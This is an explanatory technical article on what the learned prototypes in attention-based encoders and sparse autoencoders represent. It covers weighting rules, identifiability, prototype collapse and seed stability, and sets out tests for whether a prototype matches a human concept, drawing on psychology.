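# What the Learned Prototypes in Attention-Based Encoders Represent, and How to Test Whether They Match Human Concepts

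## Encoders that compare an input with learned prototypes

An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a vector, which is a list of numbers that the rest of the network uses. One family of encoders does this by comparing each input with a fixed set of vectors, called prototypes, that are learned in training and shared across all inputs. The encoder measures how well the input matches each prototype, converts the results into proportions, and outputs a mixture of the prototypes in those proportions. "Query-key prototype encoder" describes this family well enough, but it is not an established name.

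A mixture is appealing because it looks readable. If one prototype stood for "woman" and another for "zebra", the list of shares would come close to describing what the network has picked up from an input. But nobody assigns these meanings. Training runs the network on many examples, measures an error (the loss) and slightly changes every adjustable number, including the prototypes, to reduce that error. Whether any prototype matches a human concept has to be checked afterwards.

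### How the comparison works

Write x for the input, which earlier layers have already turned into numbers. The encoder then takes four steps.

1. It computes a query, q = W_Q x. W_Q is a grid of learned numbers, and multiplying by it puts x into a form suited to the comparison.
2. It scores the query against each prototype: s_i = q·k_i / τ. Here k_i is the key, the form of prototype i that takes part in the comparison. The dot means "multiply matching entries and add", which gives a large number when two vectors point the same way, zero when they stand at right angles and a negative number when they oppose each other. The divisor τ is the temperature.
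3. It turns the scores into prototype weights with a function named softmax: a_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_N)), for N prototypes. The weights are all positive and sum to 1.
4. It mixes: z = a_1 v_1 + … + a_N v_N. Here v_i is the value, the form of prototype i that goes into the output, and z is the compressed vector.

Some encoders use one vector as both key and value, while others derive the key and value from the prototype using separate matrices.

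A small example has three prototypes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), each serving as its own key and value. The query is (2, 1) and τ = 1. The scores are 2, 1 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which sum to about 10.24, so the weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The output z is 0.72 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (−1, 0), or about (0.71, 0.27). For any query, z stays inside the triangle whose corners are the three values. Because z depends on the input only through the weights, it loses any information about the input that does not affect them.

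Temperature controls how evenly the encoder spreads the weights. With τ = 0.1 the same three scores become 20, 10 and −20, and the first prototype takes more than 99.99% of the mixture. With τ = 10 the weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. So "this input uses a single prototype" can be a fact about τ as much as a fact about the input. For a sense of real settings, *dIon* (2026), a method for learning from mass spectra without labels, compares each spectrum with 16,384 prototypes and uses a temperature of 0.1 in the network it is training. (That component stops at the weights and mixes nothing, and the designers discard it once training ends.)

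### Four things that "the feature" can mean

When a writer says that a prototype encoder "has a zebra feature", they may mean any of four things, and the available tests do not all examine the same one.

| Object | What it is | Tests that examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Key k_i | One vector per prototype, the same for all inputs; governs which inputs use the prototype | Looking up the nearest inputs or words; comparing prototypes between training runs |
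| Value v_i | One vector per prototype; governs what the prototype adds to the output | Deleting, swapping or amplifying a prototype and watching the model's behaviour |
| Weight a_i | One number per prototype per input | Naming a prototype from the inputs that use it most; checking the name on new inputs; matching against labelled concepts |
| Compressed vector z | One vector per input | Training a small classifier to read a label off z; comparing distances between inputs with human similarity judgements |

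A prototype's key and value can correspond to different concepts. Suppose the key matches photographs of zebras, while the value pushes the output towards "outdoor scene". Someone who names the prototype from its top images will call it "zebra", while someone who deletes it will see the network get worse at telling indoors from outdoors, and both will be right. z may also carry a concept that corresponds to a blend of two prototypes and matches neither alone, so a successful classifier on z is weak evidence about any one prototype. "Basis feature" is the safer term for the prototype vector together with the rule that determines how strongly each input uses it.

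### How many prototypes an input uses

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so with thousands of prototypes, every input uses all of them a little and the list of weights becomes too long to read easily. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that can give exact zeros. Among all lists of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, sparsemax returns the one closest to the scores in straight-line distance. It does this by subtracting a threshold from every score and setting negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1. The top prototype gets all the weight if its score is at least 1 higher than the next. For example, the scores 2, 1 and −2 just meet this condition, so the threshold is 1 and the weights are (1, 0, 0). If the second score were 1.5, the threshold would be 1.25 and the weights (0.75, 0.25,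 0).

Adding the same constant to every score leaves both softmax and sparsemax weights unchanged. An input with scores of −8, −9 and −12 agrees with none of the prototypes, yet it gets the same softmax weights as the input in the worked example. A weight of 0.72 therefore means that the input is closer to this prototype than to the others, but not that whatever the prototype stands for is present.

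*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019), an early member of the family, shows how much the choice of rule matters in practice. It uses training examples as prototypes. The network turns the input into a query and a database of stored examples into keys and values, then bases its decision on the weighted mixture. Arık and Pfister counted how many examples it takes, for a typical input, to account for 95% of the weight. On handwritten digits the median was 1,648 under softmax and 5 under sparsemax, with accuracy of 99.66% and 99.69%. On census records, where the task is to predict income, the counts were 12,419 and 67, again at nearly equal accuracy. Networks that are equally good at a task can therefore differ in whether a person could realistically check the examples behind a decision. However, when Arık and Pfister forced the count down to one or two, the chosen examples sometimes looked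 less meaningful, because the network relied on whatever detail separated the classes.

### Free vectors, and prototypes in the role of queries

A prototype in ProtoAttend is a picture or a record that anyone can look at. Later designs mostly use free vectors instead, which start as arbitrary numbers and are adjusted during training. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) builds a language model around such vectors. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes another, in which the active prototypes rebuild the model's hidden state (its internal vector at a given position in the text) and the model's ordinary output layer turns that into scores for the next word. This avoids a separate table linking every prototype to every word in the vocabulary, which would be prohibitively large. It also lets people inspect a prototype's value by passing that prototype alone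 through the output layer to see which words score highest. The key can't be inspected this way, so people have to work out what it responds to by looking at which inputs use it.

In another branch, which includes Perceiver, Slot Attention and DETR, the learned vectors are instead the queries, and the input supplies the keys and values. *Learning Shared Sentiment Prototypes for Adaptive Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Su, Tian and Song, 2026) uses this design to estimate a speaker's sentiment from the words, sound and images of a video. Each prototype in a small learned bank queries the text, the audio and the video frames in turn, and retrieves a weighted mixture of moments from each. Because the same bank is used for all three, the response to prototype 5 in the audio can be compared with the response to prototype 5 in the text.

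When prototypes are keys, the attention weights divide an input among the prototypes. In Su and colleagues' model the prototypes are queries, so the weights divide each prototype's attention among the moments of the recording, and every prototype produces an output for every input. Inputs therefore can't be sorted directly by how much they use a given prototype, and one has to look at which moments receive the most weight from that prototype. Su and colleagues expect each prototype to come to represent one recurring kind of emotional cue during training, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

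### Sparse autoencoders as close relatives

Much of what researchers know about testing learned features comes from a related technique, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained on the activations of a first, which are the numbers the first network's layers produce as it runs. It reconstructs each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Single neurons are usually hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, so that the features overlap. Researchers use SAEs to try to separate these overlapping features.

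In the notation above, an SAE also computes a dot product between the input and a key for each dictionary entry, and it also adds up values. What differs is the step in between. The usual SAEs apply ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves the rest alone, or top-k, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. Neither makes the results sum to 1. Applied to the scores of the worked example, with the same three vectors as values, the four rules give this:

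| Rule | Weights from scores 2, 1, −2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | (0.71, 0.27) |
| Sparsemax | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 2, 1, 0 | (2, 1) |
| ReLU | 2, 1, 0 | (2, 1) |

ReLU and top-2 recover the query (2, 1) exactly, but softmax and sparsemax cannot because the query lies outside the triangle. ReLU and top-2 give the same result here only because exactly two of the three scores are positive. With scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, ReLU would keep all three and top-2 would drop the last. A ReLU SAE usually needs an extra penalty in its loss to keep the number of active entries small. Top-k avoids this penalty but requires fixing the number in advance.

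In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build an SAE as a prototype encoder. The activation is the query, one learned dictionary supplies both keys and values, and sparsemax sets the weights, so the number of active entries varies from input to input. The only loss is reconstruction error. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the trained SAE used an average of 24 of its 49,152 entries per image.

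To test the entries, Wang and colleagues put the SAE inside CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They replaced CLIP's internal vectors with reconstructions from only the entries that each class of image uses most often, and checked whether CLIP still named the class correctly. With ten entries per class, ImageNet accuracy was 22.2% for a standard ReLU SAE. The attention-style architecture alone raised that to 24.1%, sparsemax alone to 39.7%, and the two together to 42.1%. Most of the gain thus comes from sparsemax, the rule that turns scores into weights. The result shows most directly that the information about a class is concentrated in fewer entries. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of better concepts, but a dictionary could do well on this test with entries that no person would recognise.

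Sparsemax also had a lower reconstruction error than top-k in their tests on GPT-2 Small, an older language model, at 0.005 against 0.014 with a dictionary of 3,072 entries. Doubling the dictionary raised the errors to 0.038 and 0.059, which is odd because a larger dictionary should be able to do at least as well. Something in the training besides the weighting rule seems to affect the error a lot.

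### The rule also decides what can show up

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that ReLU, top-k and sparsemax each return the point in a permitted set that is nearest to the scores. The set is all non-negative lists for ReLU, non-negative lists with at most k entries above zero for top-k, and non-negative lists that sum to 1 for sparsemax. The permitted set shapes the region of inputs in which an entry can be active. An entry in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

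They tested this on artificial data in which clusters of points represented concepts. On a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, the best entries of the ReLU SAE reached an F1 score of at most 0.5 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops with both misses and false alarms). When the clusters ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions, Top-k reconstructed a cluster well only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension, so no single small k suited them all.

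Their own design, SpaDE, got a perfect F1 score on the awkward cluster. It applies sparsemax to distances instead of dot products, scoring each prototype w_i as −λ‖x − w_i‖², where λ corresponds to 1/τ. The squared distance term −‖x − w_i‖² expands to 2x·w_i − ‖w_i‖² − ‖x‖², and the last term is the same for every prototype, so it doesn't affect the sparsemax weights. The score is therefore equivalent to a dot product with a penalty that grows with the prototype's length. If all prototypes have equal length, the two kinds of score give the same weights, apart from a change of temperature.

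Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best choice in general, and they restricted their tests to mutually exclusive concepts. This restriction probably favours encoders whose prototypes compete for a fixed total weight. Most inputs contain several concepts at once, a case that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They distinguish "concepts as directions", which an SAE can scale freely and add together, from "concepts as points", which an encoder with weights that sum to 1 can only average. They prove that if the points lie close to the data, each point encodes one joint configuration of the concepts that occur together, and no point lies close to a single concept. In a collection of coloured shapes, such a prototype would represent "red square" rather than "red".

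### What the training objective leaves out

That proof depends heavily on the condition that the points lie close to the data, and a toy case shows why. Let the first number of an input be its colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and the second its shape (1 for square, −1 for circle). The four possible inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The task is to rebuild them with four prototypes and sparsemax, using the input itself as the query and setting τ = 1.

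One encoder places its prototypes on the four inputs. A red square, (1, 1), then gets scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2, so all the weight goes to the "red square" prototype and the output is (1, 1). A second encoder has the keys (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and each value is twice its key. The red square gets scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the "red" and "square" prototypes each get half the weight and the output is ½ × (2, 0) + ½ × (0, 2), which is again (1, 1). Both encoders rebuild all four inputs with zero loss, although most people would say that the first encoder's prototypes are combinations and the second's are concepts.

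Real training objectives are more complex than this one, but they also have no term that refers to a human concept a prototype ought to match. ProtoAttend's loss rewards the right label, a language model's loss rewards a good prediction of the next word, and an SAE's loss rewards an accurate reconstruction, in some versions with a penalty on using many entries. Labels come from people, but they specify only the final answer, not what each prototype contributes to it. So when a trained prototype seems to mean "red" or "zebra", the match may come from the structure of the data, from the architecture, or from a generous reading of the examples by the person looking at them, and a low loss is compatible with all three.

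## What training fixes about the prototypes and what it leaves free

The two toy encoders for coloured shapes learned different prototypes, but both reached zero loss. Larger encoders have the same problem in several forms. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the training objective fix it, so that retraining would recover it. A prototype that isn't identifiable could have been different without making the encoder worse, so a name for it describes one training run more than it describes the data.

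The least harmful thing training leaves free is the order of the prototypes. Swapping prototypes 3 and 7, keys and values together, leaves every output unchanged, so prototype 3 in one run has no particular connection with prototype 3 in another. Researchers who compare runs therefore match prototypes by similarity, but the similarity between two prototypes can itself be arbitrary.

### Keys can change while the weights stay the same

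Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Multiply every query by A and every key by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of A's inverse (transposing swaps rows and columns). The scores do not move:

(Aq)·(A⁻ᵀk_i) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk_i = q·k_i

The encoder can make this change for free because W_Q is a learned matrix, and training could just as well have arrived at AW_Q.

In the worked example the keys were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the query (2, 1) gave scores of 2, 1 and −2. We can replace the second key with (3, 1) and every query (a, b) with (a, b − 3a), so that (2, 1) becomes (2, −5). The scores are still 2, 1 and −2, and the two encoders also give identical scores on every other input. But the first two keys, which were at right angles, now point in almost the same direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and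 −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and for these two keys it has risen from 0 to 0.95. So an observation like "the zebra key lies close to the horse key" may mean nothing by itself.

Many training recipes penalise large weights, which narrows the choice of A but makes the resulting angles depend on the penalty as well as the data. Encoders that compute keys and values from a prototype with two separate matrices have an extra freedom, because those matrices can undo any invertible change to the prototypes.

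The score also equals x·(W_Qᵀk_i)/τ, which compares the input directly with the vector W_Qᵀk_i. A cancels out of this vector, so anyone who wants to compare keys by angle should probably first convert each key k_i to W_Qᵀk_i, which lies in the input space.

Even then, adding the same vector c to every key leaves the softmax and sparsemax weights unchanged, because it shifts every prototype's score for a given input by the same amount, q·c/τ. For example, adding (5, 5) to the three original keys gives (6, 5), (5, 6) and (4, 5). The scores for the query (2, 1) become 17, 16 and 13, and the softmax weights are still 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. But the first and third keys, which used to point in opposite directions, now have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Only the differences between keys affect the weights, so a search for the words nearest to a raw key may mostly return words near c. Subtracting the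 average key from every key removes this ambiguity.

Training leaves the values free in similar ways if a learned linear layer follows the encoder, because that layer can undo an invertible linear transformation or a shift of z. Training mostly removes this freedom when z has to match a fixed target. For example, an SAE has to reconstruct the activation it receives, so researchers can compare its values between runs directly.

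### Different weights can give the same output

Suppose people have named four prototypes "hot", "cold", "loud" and "quiet", and their values are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), respectively. The output z = (0, 0) can come from half "hot" and half "cold", from half "loud" and half "quiet", or from a quarter of each of the four. The layers after the encoder receive only z, so their output is the same in all three cases, even though the weights seem to describe different things.

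The weights behind every output are unique only if there are few enough prototypes. The limit is three in a plane, where the prototypes form the corners of a triangle, and d + 1 in d dimensions. GPT-2 Small's internal vectors have 768 numbers each, so the limit is 769, but researchers commonly train dictionaries of 16,384 entries or more on it. Some outputs still have unique weights when the limit is exceeded. In the example, only outputs inside the region that the values enclose are ambiguous. The points (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) lie on its edge, so (1, 0) comes only from "hot", and (0.5, 0.5) only from equal parts of "hot" and "loud".

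A trained encoder's keys still determine the weights it assigns to each input. But another encoder with different keys could assign different weights and produce the same z, and the loss would be the same for both.

Three common design choices reduce these freedoms, though none of them removes all three:

| Freedom | Query is the input itself (no W_Q) | One vector serves as key and value | Sparse weights |
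|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaping queries and keys with A | Gone, unless an earlier layer can undo it | Gone, unless a later layer can undo it | Remains |
| Adding one vector to every key | Remains | Gone, unless a later layer can undo it | Remains under sparsemax, gone under ReLU and top-k |
| Different weights, same z | Remains | Remains | Smaller, but not gone |

The output (0.5, 0) can come from three quarters "hot" and one quarter "cold", or from half "hot" and a quarter each of "loud" and "quiet". A preference for sparsity selects the first mixture because it has two active prototypes rather than three. At (0, 0), two different mixtures each have two active prototypes, so sparsity doesn't favor either one.

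### A key matters only through the queries it meets

Some parts of a key may also have no effect on its scores. If every query has 0 as its third entry, a key's third entry could be 7 or −7 and the scores would be the same. Real queries seldom leave a dimension unused, but they may vary very little in some dimensions. Differences among low scores also hardly matter. A prototype that scores 10 below the top one gets about 0.00005 times the top one's weight, and dropping to 12 below makes no practical difference. Much of the difference between two keys can therefore be irrelevant to the encoder's output.

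Researchers have run into this problem with ordinary attention layers, where the input supplies both the queries and the keys. One remedy is to train two sparse dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention weights instead of the vectors, and then delete the pairs of entries that don't affect the weights. The method uses pairs because the score is a dot product, which has one term for each pair of query and key features. If a query is f₁ + 2f₂ and a key is g₁ + g₂, the score is f₁·g₁ + f₁·g₂ + 2f₂·g₁ + 2f₂·g₂. A query feature for months might have a large product with a key feature for numbers, which would help the model complete a date. Looking at either feature alone would not reveal this.

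In a prototype encoder, the keys are the same for all inputs, so the table of pairs becomes a list, for each prototype, of the query features that raise its score and by how much. Two unrelated features can both raise the score, which makes the prototype polysemantic even though its key is a single vector.

### Why a dot-product key need not look like an input

Dot-product scoring gives no reason to expect a learned prototype to be a typical example, although the word "prototype" suggests one. Suppose there are two classes of input, one at (5, 1) and one at (5, −1), with the query equal to the input and τ = 1. The keys (0, 1) and (0, −1) score the first class at 1 and −1, which separates the classes, although neither key is near any input. These keys encode the contrast between the classes. The keys (0, 10) and (0, −10) are even further from the inputs and separate the classes more sharply,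 with scores of 10 and −10. A loss that rewards confident classification therefore pushes the keys outward.

Whether scoring by distance keeps the keys close to the data depends on the function of distance. With the negative squared distance, the input (5, 1) scores −25 and −29 against the keys (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the keys sit on the two classes, the scores are 0 and −4. The gap is 4 in both cases, so softmax gives the same weights. Moving the keys out to (0, 10) and (0, −10) widens the gap to 40, so here too the loss favours keys that resemble nothing in the data.

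Taking the negative logarithm of the squared distance changes this, because softmax then makes each weight proportional to one over the squared distance. The weights now depend on the ratio of the distances rather than their difference. With keys at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the input's weights are 0.54 and 0.46. If the keys are on the classes themselves, the correct key gets almost all the weight.

In *Inverse distance weighting attention*, McCarter (2023) tested these rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 20 prototypes and an ordinary classification loss. Only the negative-log rule produced keys that resembled digits. With that rule, the network classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.15% for dot-product softmax and 95.99% for a plain ReLU layer. Accuracy was 83.63% with negative squared distance and 11.35% with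 each of two other distance rules, which is roughly chance for ten digits.

Making the keys recognisable reduced accuracy somewhat in this experiment, and scoring by distance alone did not make them recognisable. The network was also very small and compared its keys with raw pixels. In a deep network the query is an internal vector, so a person could not look at a key even if it coincided with a typical query.

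### Prototype collapse

Designers can also pull prototypes towards the data by adding a loss that penalizes distance. This makes another failure, prototype collapse, more likely. In prototype collapse, several prototypes become the same vector. Two prototypes with identical keys and values receive identical updates, so ordinary training will not separate them again. If all the prototypes merge, z is the same for every input.

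DDCL-Attention, which Cirrincione and Kumar (2026) describe in *Collapse-Free Prototype Readout Layer for Transformer Encoders*, is a prototype encoder built to resist this. Each prototype p_i serves as key and value, and the weights come from applying softmax to −‖q − p_i‖²/T, with T as the temperature. The extra loss is the weighted squared distance from the query to the prototypes. Cirrincione (2026), in *DDCL*, proved that it splits exactly into two parts:

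Σ a_i‖q − p_i‖² = ‖q − z‖² + Σ a_i‖p_i − z‖²

On the right, ‖q − z‖² is the reconstruction error, and the sum is a "diversity" term, V, which measures how spread out the prototypes in the mixture are. The identity follows from writing q − p_i as (q − z) + (z − p_i) and expanding the square. The cross term contains Σ a_i(z − p_i), which is zero because z is the weighted average of the prototypes.

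With single numbers, let q = 1 and let two prototypes at 0 and 6 have a weight of ½ each. Then z = 3, the loss is ½ × 1 + ½ × 25 = 13, the reconstruction error is 4 and V is 9. (Cirrincione and Kumar's formula for the reconstruction error uses the distance to the nearest prototype, which would be 1 here and would break the equality. The algebra in their proof supports the version above.)

V is the spread of the prototypes. Training lowers a loss that includes V, so V by itself draws the prototypes together. With the weights held constant, each step moves every prototype towards the query. Both papers describe the gradient of V as a force that keeps prototypes apart, which seems to have the direction wrong.

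Two prototypes can separate when different inputs favour different ones. Take inputs at −1 and 1, and prototypes at −0.1 and 0.1. Whether these prototypes separate depends on the temperature T. At T = 1, the input at 1 gives the prototype at 0.1 a weight of 0.60 and pulls it outward with a strength of 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54. The input at −1 gives it a weight of 0.40 and pulls it inward with a strength of 0.40 × 1.1 = 0.44. The prototype therefore moves outward, and the two separate. At T = 8, the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, so the outward pull is 0.46 and the inward pull is 0.54, and the prototypes merge.

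The formal guarantee that prototypes stay apart comes from a repulsion term that Cirrincione and Kumar add to the loss for their theorem. The term sums 1/‖p_j − p_k‖² over all pairs of prototypes, so it grows without limit as two prototypes approach each other. In an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the total loss never rises, and prototypes that start apart can never meet.

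This keeps the prototypes distinct, which is a much weaker property than being meaningful. The repulsion term depends only on the distances between prototypes, so rotating the whole set leaves it unchanged, and a set of random vectors would satisfy it equally well. In one of Cirrincione and Kumar's tests, DDCL-Attention sorted posts from 20 internet discussion groups using 20 prototypes and no labels. Under the best possible pairing of prototypes with groups, 17.5% of the posts were assigned to the correct group, compared with 19.6% for k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

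Even the reported evidence that the prototypes are distinct needs care. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Cirrincione and Kumar found all 64 prototypes in use from the first pass through the data, compared with 18.8% for a conventional design that assigns each vector to a single prototype. They counted a prototype as used if its average weight exceeded 0.01. But 64 equal weights are about 0.016 each, so an encoder that ignored its input would also score 100%. They report that something close to this happened, with almost uniform weights and grey reconstructed images. On MNIST, distinctness also depended on the relative speed of learning. The prototypes stayed apart when the earlier layers learned at most a tenth as fast as the prototypes did, and collapsed within 50 passes when the two speeds were equal.

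### How often features return with a new random seed

The direct test of identifiability is to retrain with a new seed, which sets different random starting numbers, and see which prototypes reappear. Researchers have done this extensively with SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs of 32,768 entries on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the entries one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the keys and once for the values, which SAE papers call encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

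By this standard, 42% of the features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a match is very unlikely to happen by chance. But two "shared" features 45 degrees apart can still respond to somewhat different things.

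Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a value vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in roughly three quarters of the runs. That is well above the 42% Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia, but they used a different model and dictionary size, and required keys to match as well.

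The features that come back also contribute more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. Deleting these stable features damaged both much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about spelling. Automatically written descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable features.

With longer training, the unstable group's share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same region, a version of the "hot" and "loud" ambiguity. To check whether this could happen, they generated artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane, far too many for two dimensions to keep separate.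 SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs still agreed on the plane itself better than chance. This shows one way unstable features can arise, but it does not show that all the unstable features in GPT-2 arise that way.

The weighting rule also affects how stable the features are. On the same GPT-2 activations, a ReLU SAE with a similar number of active entries had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable, but it accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for top-k. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable. Other researchers have found top-k more stable, and differences in what each group counts as an independent run may partly explain the disagreement.

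That question became central to a dispute about a design that resembles a prototype encoder. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched dictionary entries, and found a value of around 0.5 for top-k SAEs on the vision model DINOv2. The paper proposed an alternative that requires each entry to be a weighted average of representative data points, and reported that it was about as stable as older methods such as k-means.

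Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this stability to every archetypal run starting from the same dictionary. The distance between runs was therefore zero before training, and the comparison did not test whether different starts would converge. When they gave the runs different random starts on Pythia 160M, the average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) between nearest entries fell to about 0.35 for the archetypal design and about 0.17 for an ordinary top-k SAE. In this setting, restricting entries to averages of real data made the runs agree less than those of the ordinary SAE.

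Brzozowski and Chung also found a flaw in the measurement, the same one that shifting the keys creates. Activations often have a large mean, and vectors that share this offset look similar regardless of what else they encode. When Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean, the average cosine similarity between the representative points for Pythia fell from 0.362 to 0.002.

This suggests caution about applying the SAE procedure unchanged to prototype encoders. With a learned W_Q, two runs can compute identical weights from keys that look unrelated, and an offset shared by the keys can make unrelated ones look alike. It is safer to run the encoders from both runs on the same inputs and match prototypes whose weights are correlated across those inputs.

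High stability across independent starts is good evidence that the data, architecture and objective together determine a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share collapsed when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the measure is sensitive to what a model has learned. But a feature that training determines need not be a human concept. In the coloured shapes example, suppose an encoder has four prototypes, a low temperature and the DDCL loss. The loss comes close to zero only if one prototype sits on each of the four inputs, so every successful run finds "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", and none finds "red".

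A feature can also have an accurate description but be paired with a very different feature in a second run. One feature that Paulo and Belrose examined responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That description predicted where the feature was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1, well above the average of 0.72, but the feature it was paired with in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10.

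## What it would take for a prototype to match a human concept

Whether a prototype for "red square" matches a human concept depends on what a human concept is. Psychologists and philosophers have given several answers, which suggest different standards for a match.

### What psychologists mean by a concept

In the classical theory, a concept is a definition made up of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. The stock example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), is "bachelor", which breaks down into "unmarried" and "man". The theory is attractive because the same conditions would explain how people learn a concept, how they use it to sort things, and what it refers to.

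A definition doesn't explain why people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed that people sort things by the properties that members of a category typically have. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked people to list attributes of items that others had rated for typicality. The more attributes an item shared with the rest of its category, the more typical it tended to be. A robin flies, sings and nests in trees, as many birds do, while a penguin does none of these. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* adds that a penguin also resembles a fish, because it swims expertly and has fin-like wings.

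A rival theory holds that people store a few examples, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and compare new things with those. Another stresses causal knowledge. Children reliably judge that a skunk that comes to look and behave like a cat is still a skunk. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers now accept that people use all of these kinds of information at different times. It uses "concept" only for the mental representation that gives access to this information and that people can freely recombine with other concepts in thought. For testing a network, a human concept can workably be defined as a way of grouping things that people can apply to new cases, reason with and combine with other concepts. It may have no exact definition and no word for it.

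A human concept may also lack a sharp boundary. *Natural categories: Well defined or fuzzy sets?* reports an experiment in which 30 undergraduates decided whether items belonged to categories. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On in-between items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other, and often with their own answers from an earlier session. This is a reason not to demand perfect agreement between a prototype and a human concept, since two people wouldn't reach it.

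The evidence for Rosch's prototype theory comes from how people rate and sort things, so it has no bearing on a network's prototypes, which are learned vectors, despite the shared name. Softmax weights can still resemble typicality ratings. Suppose a robin scores 4 on a "bird" prototype and 0 on a "fish" prototype, while a penguin scores 3 and 2. Their "bird" weights are then 0.98 and 0.73, which makes the penguin look like a less typical bird. But softmax gives graded weights for any prototypes, even meaningless ones.

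Some designers build a connection to human concepts into training. *Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021), which was inspired by psychology, trains a network on pairs of pictures of simple shapes. Each pair comes with information about which attribute the two shapes share. If they share a colour, for example, the training procedure swaps the colour parts of their codes and rewards the network for still rebuilding both pictures. The prototypes start as random vectors, but a human concept affects the loss. Most of the encoders described so far have no such supervision.

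### Four claims about a match

"This prototype matches the concept 'zebra'" can mean any of four things, and each claim here includes the ones before it.

1. **Coverage.** On a given collection of inputs, the prototype is active where people would apply the concept and inactive elsewhere. "Active" means that its weight exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.
2. **Generalisation.** The same holds for new kinds of input.
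3. **Use.** The rest of the network uses the prototype as a person would use the concept.
4. **Similarity.** The prototype is most similar to the prototypes whose concepts people judge most similar.

A prototype can cover a concept in one dataset without generalising to others. In a collection of wildlife photographs where zebras are the only striped things, a stripe detector covers "zebra" perfectly, but if street scenes were added, it would respond to pedestrian crossings too.

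A prototype can also generalise without being used the way people use a concept. It might respond to zebras in photographs, drawings and toy shops, even though the later layers don't use its value. People use concepts for much more than sorting. Noba's *Categories and Concepts* gives the example of someone who learns that one projector has a halogen bulb and expects other projectors to have one too. A comparable test would teach a network a new fact about some zebras, then check whether its predictions about other zebras change and whether the prototype causes the change.

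A network can use a prototype the way people use a concept, even if the prototype's similarity scores don't match human judgments. For example, a "zebra" prototype might lead the network to predict hooves and grazing, yet score barcodes second only to zebras because both have stripes. People would consider horses more similar to zebras than barcodes are.

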